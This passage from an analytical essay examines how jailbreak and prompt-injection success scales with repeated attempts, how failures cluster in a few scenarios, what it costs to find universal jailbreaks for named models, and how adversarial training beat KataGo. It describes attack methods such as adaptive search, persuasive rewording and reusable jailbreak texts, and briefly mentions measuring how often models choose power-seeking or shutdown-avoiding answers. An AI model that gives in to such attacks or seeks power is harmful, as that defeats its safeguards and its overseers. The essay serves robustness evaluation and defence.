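The gap can become very large with more attempts, because extra attempts don't help on requests the attacker has already broken and barely help on those where p is close to zero. The table shows this for the three imaginary models from earlier sections. Model A fails 0.1% of the time on every input, model C fails 10% of the time on 1% of inputs, and model B always fails on 0.1% of inputs. Each figure is the share of inputs on which the model has failed at least once.

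| Attempts on each input | Model A | Model C | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.65% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The models differ only if the attacker keeps trying the same input. Comparing the published success rate per attempt with the published share of requests broken within k attempts can therefore show whether failures are evenly spread.

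### Why the last requests take so long

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied the shape of this curve using data from two earlier experiments. In one, the Pythia family of language models made repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. In the other, Hughes and colleagues tried to jailbreak Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 models by making random alterations to 159 harmful prompts. For most of the models,

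−log(average success within k attempts) ≈ a · k⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants. When few requests still resist, the left side is almost equal to the share that do, so this share shrinks as a power of k. If b is 0.5, for example, cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many attempts.

This was puzzling, because the chance of no success in k attempts at any one request should fall exponentially, as (1 − p)ᵏ. Schaeffer and colleagues checked individual problems and prompts and found that it did, and that the power law appeared only in the average across them.

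It comes from the requests with very small p. After k attempts, the attacker has broken most requests with p well above 1/k and few of those with p well below it. Suppose the density of requests near p = 0 is C · p^(b−1), for some constant C. For small p, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp), so the share that survives is approximately

∫ C · p^(b−1) · e^(−kp) dp = C · Γ(b) · k⁻ᵇ

where Γ(b), the gamma function, depends only on b. Adding up many exponential curves with different rates has produced a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, that a power law in k requires a density of this form near zero.

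In the simplest case, b = 1 and p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of requests that survive k attempts is then exactly 1/(k + 1), so 1% survive 99 attempts. If p were one half for every request, each would have less than a one in 10²⁹ chance of surviving that many.

If p never falls below some minimum, the power law no longer holds. Llama 3 8B was the exception in the jailbreaking data. Hughes and colleagues jailbroke it on every prompt within their limit on attempts, and the share of prompts that had not yet succeeded fell faster than any power law as attempts increased.

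A tester can't measure values of p much smaller than one over the number of attempts, but those values determine b. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore counted the requests that had no successes and chose a smooth distribution of p that predicts the same number. On artificial data with a known b, this method had about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the curve itself.

### Is it really a power law?

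Researchers disagreed in 2026 about whether the law holds for jailbreaks. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) says that Feng and colleagues assume p follows a beta distribution, which gives a power law with a fixed exponent, and use a hundred attempts to predict the result of a thousand. It says that Halder and colleagues report that the power law eventually gives way to exponential decay. Biroli argues that the exponent is not fixed and that the exponential decay is an effect of small datasets.

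To test this, Biroli ran 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 400 harmful prompts on two Qwen2.5 models. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between a hundred and a thousand attempts, with no sign of levelling off. A log-normal distribution of p, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve, would produce this pattern. Such a distribution has too few extremely small values to produce a power law, so the curve keeps getting steeper.

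Biroli fitted this account to the first hundred altered versions and predicted how many prompts would survive up to 10,000 versions. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 for both models, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' method. An ordinary power law did worse because the true curve steepens, so a fixed exponent predicts too many surviving prompts. A developer who relied on it would overestimate the model's resistance to an attacker who keeps trying.

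The exponential decay is mostly an arithmetic consequence of using a finite set of prompts, one of which is the hardest to break. Once only that prompt is likely to be unbroken, the share of the P prompts that survive k attempts is (1 − p)ᵏ/P, where p is the chance that a single attempt breaks the hardest prompt. This share falls exponentially with k. Biroli took random subsets of the 400 prompts and found that the exponential phase began later in larger subsets, as expected if the size of the dataset causes it.

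The evidence against a fixed exponent is good, but it covers a narrow range of models and attacks. Biroli tested open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly altered prompts by adding noise to their internal representation, which an outsider can't do to a commercial chatbot. The automated judge also overcounted successful attacks. When humans checked one model's answers, only 14% of those the judge had flagged were actually harmful. The predictions were about as good with a stricter judge, so the shape of the curve seems more reliable than its height. The commercial models for which Hughes and colleagues first reported a power law may still behave differently.

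All three positions require p to vary widely between prompts. Biroli also found large differences between altered versions of the same prompt. In one model, a linear formula applied to the model's internal state after it had read an altered prompt, but before it began its response, explained 69% of the variation in how often that version succeeded. Much of the seemingly random variation in success between alterations therefore depends on the input, and an attacker who keeps a version that worked will often be able to reuse it.

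### Applying the test to Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives both numbers needed for the comparison. It reports three tests of indirect prompt injection. In two of them, an automated attacker called Shade, built by the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts per scenario. The third test used a web browser and had ten attempts per scenario. The table gives the results with the model's extended reasoning on and without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. The last column is the number of scenarios multiplied by 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the overall success rate and k is the number of attempts per scenario.

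| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Expected if evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Web browsing | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 |

In computer use, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate there was 7.5%, which gives an attacker a better-than-even chance of at least one success within nine attempts. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. If the 15 successes had been independent and equally likely to fall in any of the 14 scenarios, the chance of all of them landing in the same one would have been about one in 10¹⁶.

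The coding results are less extreme, but the successes are still far from evenly spread. If about 45 successes were spread at random over 40 scenarios, between 23 and 31 scenarios would nearly always have at least one. In fact, only 13 did. In the 11 browser scenarios where any attack succeeded, attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time.

Anthropic also ran 1,130 attacks from a benchmark based on the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The chance of success was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the second figure would be 3.0%. Rounding alone doesn't quite explain the gap, because any value that rounds to 0.2% would give at least 2.2%. One vulnerable scenario among the benchmark's 28, with a success rate of 5.6% per attempt, would produce almost exactly these results, but so would many other patterns of vulnerability.

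### What the comparison can't settle

The formula assumes independent attempts, but an attacker that learns bases later attempts on earlier ones. Gray Swan trained Shade directly on the 14 computer-use scenarios. If Shade found one attack that worked and then used variations of it, the 15 successes amount to a single discovery, which had to happen in some scenario. They would still show that Shade could repeat the failure, but not that the scenario where it happened was weaker than the other 13. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained the attacker on earlier Claude models and didn't retrain it on Opus 5, which reduces this problem.

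The test also covered only 14 scenarios. Since this attacker broke one of them, the share of similar scenarios it could break might plausibly be anything from a fraction of 1% to about a third. The overall success rate also depends on which scenarios the testers included. Adding another 14 as resistant as the 13 that the attacker failed to break would have halved the rate without making Opus 5 any safer.

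A short series of attempts may also hide differences in vulnerability between scenarios. Until the number of attempts (k) times the success rate per attempt (p) gets close to 1 in the weak scenarios, doubling the attempts nearly doubles the successes, whether they are spread evenly or concentrated in a few scenarios. Only around that point does the curve bend noticeably. The bend is obvious at higher success rates, such as those VentureBeat reported from Anthropic for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, working in a graphical interface without safeguards. Attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the attacker would have reached 78.6% by the eighth attempt.

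### Claude Fable 5.1 and a stronger attacker

In September, Anthropic repeated the tests on Opus 5 and also ran them on Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current Fable 5.2. This time, an older model could answer if a separate classifier flagged a request as a possible cybersecurity or biology risk, so the results are for combinations of models.

| Test and model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Expected if evenly spread |
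|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 4 |
| Computer use, Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 |
| Web browsing, Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 21 |
| Web browsing, Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 26 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 40 |
| Coding, Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |

Fable 5.1's result in computer use matches an even spread, but only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, too few to show much of a pattern. Opus 5 again failed in just one scenario, where five attempts succeeded this time. Anthropic doesn't identify the scenario, so it may not be the same one as in July.

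In the browser tests, the attacker couldn't learn from Opus 5's responses, because Anthropic prepared the attacks by testing an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then reused them. Opus 5 still failed in only a third as many scenarios as we would expect if its failures were spread evenly. Some of the prepared attacks may have been better than others, so this doesn't show that the scenarios themselves differ in difficulty. But in the seven scenarios where Opus 5 failed, about one attempt in three succeeded, so these attacks were often repeatable.

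The coding results provide little evidence about Fable 5.1 itself, because Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. A recognisable feature of the input, its resemblance to a cybersecurity request, determined which model faced the attack.

On an enlarged version of the injection benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% within 15. The failures were concentrated in graphical-interface tasks, where the rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools. The overall rates don't reveal this concentration, because they match what an even spread would produce. Anthropic reports five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, which would give 1.0% within 15 attempts if failures were evenly spread (the rounded 0.1% would give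 1.5%). Even in graphical tasks, a single attempt succeeded only about 0.3% of the time, so 15 attempts were too few for the success rate to level off noticeably.

Gray Swan also trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 coding scenarios, 90.93% of its attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, and it broke all 40. Nobody could have predicted this by extending the curve from the weaker attacker's 2.68%, because p depends on both the attacker and the model, and the formula only extrapolates from one attempt to many by the same attacker.

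### The first failures and the last

The power law describes the requests that take the most attempts to produce a failure, but an operator usually cares more about the ones that fail first. These two groups are at opposite ends of the distribution of p, and we can infer little about one end from the other.

Suppose a model faces 1,000 different harmful requests. It fails half the time on one of them and once in a million attempts on each of the others. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer needs about two attempts once they know which request is weak, while an attacker who wants an answer to one of the others needs about 693,000 attempts for an even chance. Fixing the weak request would stop the first attacker but not hinder the second, and it would barely change the far end of the curve.

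The spread of p can therefore help or harm a defender, depending on how many attempts the attacker can make. In Biroli's model, if two systems have the same typical resistance, the one whose prompts vary more in difficulty is easier to break with few attempts, because its easiest prompts succeed early. It is also harder to break completely, because its hardest prompts take a very large number of attempts. A developer who wants to prevent even one catastrophic answer would prefer a narrow spread.

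The share of requests broken within k attempts can be falsely reassuring. If it levels off at 5% as k grows, the other 95% resist well, but the model may fail almost every time on some of the requests in that 5%.

### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict a model's first failures. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. The method is meant to estimate, from the small test alone, how badly the model will do on the worst of those later queries.

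The method relies on the fact that a query that produces no harmful answers in testing can still have a measurable chance of producing one. It has four steps:

1. Draw m queries from the same source as the later ones and estimate p for each. This can mean sampling many answers. If the developer is looking for one specific text, its probability can be calculated directly from the model.
2. Turn each p into a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for larger p.
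3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

The straight line is an assumption from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximum values. For a wide range of distributions, the highest values follow one of three standard patterns, and the line is straight in one of them, the Gumbel pattern. A straight line implies that −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

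Suppose the worst of 100 queries fails once in 10⁶ runs and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 10⁴. The tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Each further tenfold increase should shrink it by another third, to about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000, so the forecast failure rates for the worst query are 0.2% and 1.7%. A deployment of 100,000 queries would be expected to include one that fails more than once in a hundred runs, even though the worst query in the test failed only once in 10,000.

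Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside that range must often have been far outside it. A simpler method, which fitted a distribution to all the queries instead of the ten worst, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Fitting only the worst queries makes sense because typical queries provide little information about extreme ones.

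Those experiments mostly measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but much lower than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a word that indicated failure. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

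They also forecast behaviour that no attacker was trying to cause. Using 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play, they predicted how likely the worst prompt was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose multiple-choice answers such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

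A deployment can be risky even if it has no especially bad query. If the n queries have failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 63%. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk and found that it could be high even when each query was unlikely to fail. Their forecasts of the aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

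### When the forecast breaks

The forecast is based on only ten queries, so a different random sample can change it considerably. Jones and colleagues never extended a forecast by more than a factor of about a thousand, except for aggregate risk, where they reused the same queries to simulate larger deployments. Forecasting from a thousand queries to a billion would be an extension by a factor of a million, and they expect the method to work at that scale but haven't shown that it does.

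An isolated failure region is a more serious problem. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model fail, and other queries are unaffected. A sample of 1,000 queries has only a 1% chance of including the phrase. Otherwise, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and no line through them can reveal it. The method works if bad queries are more extreme versions of the fairly bad ones in the sample. About ten of Model C's weak inputs would appear in a sample of 1,000, so they would be easy to detect. Only about one of Model B's would appear, and the other scores would not rise gradually toward it.

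Like the 3/n rule, the forecast doesn't cover an attacker who chooses inputs deliberately. The failure rate then depends on the attacker's skill. Better training raised Shade's success rate on the same model and scenarios from a few percent to about 90%.

### Probabilities too small to sample

Related research estimates the average failure rate when it is too low to measure with any practical number of random tests. Wu and Hilton started this work in 2024 with a deliberately simple problem. A model reads a random input from a known distribution and always outputs its most likely next token, and the task is to estimate how often it outputs one particular token. Because the model never samples its output, each input either always produces that token or never does, as with model B.

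*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026) addresses the same problem for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. At one in a billion, a tester would need about a billion random inputs to expect a single success.

Wu and Hilton's first approach searches for inputs that produce the token, then weights the results to correct for the search, much as the cross-entropy method does. If the search finds nothing, the estimate is zero. Their second approach avoids this by working on activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally. It splits each activation into a part that favours the token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. A thousand activations give a million combinations, a few of which may produce the token even if none of the originals did. But this method assumes that the two parts are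 independent, which they generally aren't, and in practice it tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities.

The 2026 paper proposes an alternative called multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of activations reach a first threshold, a tenth of those reach a second, and so on for nine thresholds, the probability of reaching all nine is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. The method scores a population of activations by how close each comes to producing the token. It discards those below the threshold, copies the rest, and changes the copies slightly while keeping them similar to activations the model normally produces. It then repeats these steps with a higher threshold.

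No step requires a one-in-a-billion event, so the method rarely returns zero. Any error in how it describes normal activations carries through to the final estimate.

Which method is better depends on the cost of different mistakes. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule penalises underestimates more heavily. If the true probability is q and the estimate is r, the penalty is

log(r/q) + q/r − 1

An estimate ten times too high gets a penalty of about 1.4, one ten times too low gets about 6.7, and an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. To deal with zeros, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have in practice. The 2026 paper replaces their rule with one that gives zeros a large but finite penalty and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

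When the rule penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, multilevel splitting beat the recombination method on models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. When the rule penalized underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better because its errors were mostly overestimates. Someone deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate its probability.

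These are tiny models, and producing one particular token is much easier to define than giving harmful help. The techniques also need a precise description of the inputs, and a developer can only guess what users will send next year.

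## How hard is it to find a failure that can be repeated at will?

A failure region is most useful to an attacker who has the resources to find it and can then reuse it. Reuse can take very little effort. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, tested a leading Chinese model for FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they added the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

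The 0.3% error rate comes from direct requests without the added text, so it doesn't measure the text's effect. Testing more direct requests would only have made the 0.3% estimate more precise.

FAR.AI had found the same pattern in May in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which anyone can download. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), the model refused every direct request, but attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. One attack was a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor that worked without changes, so anyone who already had it could break the new model without searching for another.

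### What a search costs

Other models take more work. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker put together.

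The test set had 360 harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Timm and colleagues called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. To save money, they tried each combination on a few requests first and ran only the promising ones on the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
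|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Direct requests would barely have distinguished these models. In the chemical and explosives domains, for example, all of them refused almost all requests made without a jailbreak.

About one random combination in 16 was universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's combinations. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were about one in 56 and 46%. The expert relied on a small set of effective building blocks, so the successful attacks shared recognisable features. Someone who knows those features can find more attacks with very little searching.

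Expert attacks also tended to succeed most often where random attacks did. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains, the correlation between their success rates was 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks more effective against weaknesses that random search had already exposed. But both methods used the same 67 building blocks, so the expert had little chance of finding a different kind of weakness.

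An attacker pays for the search only once. If finding a jailbreak costs C, and it then works on a share s of N requests, then

search cost per harmful answer = C / (N × s)

A $278 search for a jailbreak that works 75% of the time adds $3.71 to the cost of each harmful answer over 100 requests, and 37 cents over 1,000. A $14,000 search would add only about $19 per answer over 1,000 requests, provided the developer didn't block the jailbreak in the meantime.

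### What it means that a model held

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held". By the 3/n rule, no success in 1,000 random combinations means that probably fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations are universal, but that could still be up to about 300,000 of the 100 million. The $14,000 figure estimates the least an attacker would probably have to spend using this toolkit, and an attacker with a better method might spend much less.

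Timm and colleagues also left adaptive attacks out of the toolkit because they considered them too expensive to run on so many combinations. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most resistant models, where fixed attacks tend to stall. The result is therefore good evidence that cheap, fixed, publicly known techniques no longer break these two models reliably, but it provides little evidence about how the models would fare against an attacker who learns from each refusal.

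The scoring probably hid some successes too. People checked a sample of 600 answers and found that the automated scorer had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of every biological attack's successes, an attack that worked on every request would score only about 67% and wouldn't count as universal. The misses can't have been that uniform, because the expert's combinations included ten universal biological jailbreaks for an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Still, the scorer's misses may account for part of the drop from ten in Grok 4.3 to none in Grok 4.5.

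### Measuring the search in hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures how hard a search is by how long it takes its experts. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The forbidden information obtained with these jailbreaks was roughly as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given.

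AISI compared two leading AI systems, released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system in about 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. Once found, the two attacks performed about equally well, and the new one was just as reusable.

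Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the time an expert needs must depend partly on luck. It also depends on the kind of request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. A developer who quotes only the five hours gives a misleading picture of the whole model.

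More recent results concern GPT-5.6, whose flagship version withstood FAR.AI's test. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the model's launch. Some of these jailbreaks took only hours to develop. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

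AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* also mentions a universal jailbreak that got cyberattack help from GPT-5.6 Sol, though this may be one of AISI's. These findings are compatible with FAR.AI's because AISI's experts could develop new attacks, while FAR.AI used a fixed set of building blocks and tested after OpenAI had dealt with the jailbreaks AISI reported.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

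Claude Fable 5 is probably the best-documented case of a model that resists attack, though people disagree about what counts as breaking it. Soon after its release in June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained useful answers from it about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the published answers came from a different model and that the others contained only general information that was already public.

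Anthropic also distinguished between getting past Fable 5's own refusals and getting past its classifiers, which are separate programs that check for the most dangerous requests. A user can sometimes coax the model into continuing after it has refused, which the company described as a longstanding limitation of nearly all language models. The classifiers are the main protection against the most dangerous requests, and Anthropic said nobody had got past them to obtain dangerous help. The distinction is reasonable, but the company was judging its own product, partly from a review of usage that outsiders can't repeat.

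The dispute led the US government to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the model, and the company withdrew it from all users to comply. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, not a universal one. A narrow jailbreak works on fewer kinds of request, but it can still be repeatable.

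The AI security group 0DIN tested jailbreaks it already knew about. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 of them worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The 11 is a minimum, because the suspension cut the testing short. But if the tests were otherwise similar, the drop from 91 to 11 means that most of the jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8 did not work on Fable 5.

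A month later, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, meaning none that succeeded on three quarters of the requests in a dangerous domain. A jailbreak can still work on some requests, so both results can be right.

### An automated attacker that learns

Opus 4.8 also resisted the attacks in FAR.AI's test. But it gave hundreds of harmful answers to an attacker that could adapt in Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Franco tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests in 55 subcategories, using another AI model to carry out the attacks without human help. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed.

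The adaptive search ran for up to three rounds, using the target's replies to improve its attempts. In a simpler attack, the attacker reworded each request once to make it more persuasive, without seeing any reply. A third method disguised each request in a fixed way, such as by encoding it. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. The bottom row combines the adaptive search and the persuasive rewording.

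| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Weakest subcategory | Phishing and ransomware, 26.7% | Misinformation, 21.7% | Psychological manipulation, 45.6% |

Fixed disguises very rarely succeeded, which fits FAR.AI's finding that fixed attacks didn't reliably break Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Adaptive search succeeded about 50 times as often as fixed disguises against Opus 4.8, and more than 100 times as often against Fable 5.

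Successes were clearly concentrated in particular subcategories. With the two methods in the bottom row combined, the average success rates were 5.8% for Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. Each model's weakest subcategory had a success rate about five to eight times its average. Even in the smallest subcategory, which has 28 requests, chance would almost never produce differences this large.

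The weak spots also differed between versions. Attacks seeking help with developing software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against either Fable model. Fable 5.1 was much more vulnerable to persuasion than Fable 5, though part of the increase may be because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1. An attacker who has found one version's weak subcategories may have to search again in the next.

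These clusters mainly help attackers who will accept any harmful answer. For example, Fable 5.1's weakness on psychological manipulation doesn't help someone who wants ransomware. A request also counts as broken if the search succeeded once, so the rates don't show how often the successful prompt would work again or whether it would work on other requests.

Just over half of the search's apparent successes against Fable 5 came in the first round (247 of 477, counted before the judges reviewed them). Franco infers that further rounds bring diminishing returns, as they would if requests differ greatly in difficulty. But the search stopped after three rounds, so it can't show how many of the remaining requests would succeed after a hundred.

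Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the attacks that used adaptive search or persuasion. Among attacks that got a non-empty response, adaptive search succeeded about equally often against Fable 5 (9.7%) and Opus 4.8 (10.1%). Franco therefore attributes most of Fable 5's advantage under adaptive search to its empty responses. But an attacker can't use an empty response, so the 5.0% in the table is the better measure of how often an attacker can expect to succeed.

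All these percentages depend on the judges. The study's original version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used a majority of three judges and put adaptive search's success rate against Opus 4.8 above 11%, compared with 8.5% in the revision. Requiring all five judges to agree would have lowered Opus 4.8's combined rate from 5.8% to 1.4%. Fable 5 was the most resistant of the three models however many judges had to agree.

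### A nearly unbeatable Go player

Judging is much simpler in the board game Go, where the rules determine who has won. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary could make only legal moves, but during training it could use KataGo's neural network to predict how KataGo would reply.

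One early adversary tricked KataGo into ending games too soon. Training it took only 20 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from ending games early, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

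The researchers repeated the training against the repaired version of KataGo and found a different weakness. The program badly misjudges large groups of its own stones that form a ring. It typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't predict a loss until one move before its opponent captures the ring.

The new adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at that setting. KataGo still lost 72% of the time when it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

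Amateur Go players can beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo by steering the game into one kind of position where KataGo fails. People had used KataGo as a training partner for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents didn't predict how it would do against this one, just as Kimi's 0.3% didn't predict the effect of the added text.

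Finding the weakness took a great deal of computation, but a person could then exploit it without a computer's help. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people later used the strategy against several other leading Go programs.

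### What retraining achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where a player was setting up the ring attack. The adversary gradually stopped winning, and by May 2023 it lost all 50 games against a new version of KataGo that examined only 32 positions per move.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, partly against the retrained versions of KataGo. The adversary won 47% of 400 games against the new KataGo at 4,096 positions per move, and 7 of 40 games at 100,000. It still used the ring, but set it up slightly differently. Someone who tested the new KataGo only with the original adversary would have concluded that it was safe.

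Retraining therefore blocked a particular attack without removing the failure region behind it. It did make the search harder, since the adversary needed 50% more training and still won less often than before. Wang and colleagues think that much more retraining of this kind might make KataGo too hard to exploit.

The Go result shows that a system can perform extremely well and still have a weakness that opponents can exploit repeatedly, but it doesn't show that every high-performing system has a weakness that someone has the resources to find. Wang and colleagues note that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

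### The tester and the attacker

Wang and colleagues had better access to KataGo than most attackers have to a commercial chatbot. They could run their own copy as often as they liked, and nobody was trying to stop them. A chatbot's operator can watch for suspicious requests and ban the people who send them. Testers who work with the developer don't have to worry about this, so a search that takes an expert tester seven hours may take much longer for an attacker who has to avoid detection.

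In other ways attackers have the advantage. Testers stop when their budget or time runs out, while attackers can continue for months and share what they find. Attackers can also practise on a model they have downloaded and hope that the attack transfers to their target. Once an attack has been found, other people can use it without this much access. The Go expert needed only some game records to learn the ring strategy, and a written jailbreak is even easier to pass on.

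Success also means different things to the two groups. AISI notes that its measure of compliance doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. According to Penligent's summary, GPT-5.6 appeared to do as well on public tests of hacking skill with AISI's jailbreaks as without them. An attacker who wants working software can check what the model produces by running it. Someone who asks for help with a biological weapon would find it much harder to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and so to know whether a jailbreak had worked.

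How long a jailbreak remains useful depends on who controls the model. OpenAI could act on AISI's jailbreaks before GPT-5.6 reached the public. But nobody can recall the copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on them will keep working. An attacker can also choose another model. If Grok 4.5 is capable enough for the purpose, the attacker can find a universal jailbreak for it for about $58, regardless of how much it would cost to break Fable 5.

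## Do scale, training and safeguards remove the weak regions?

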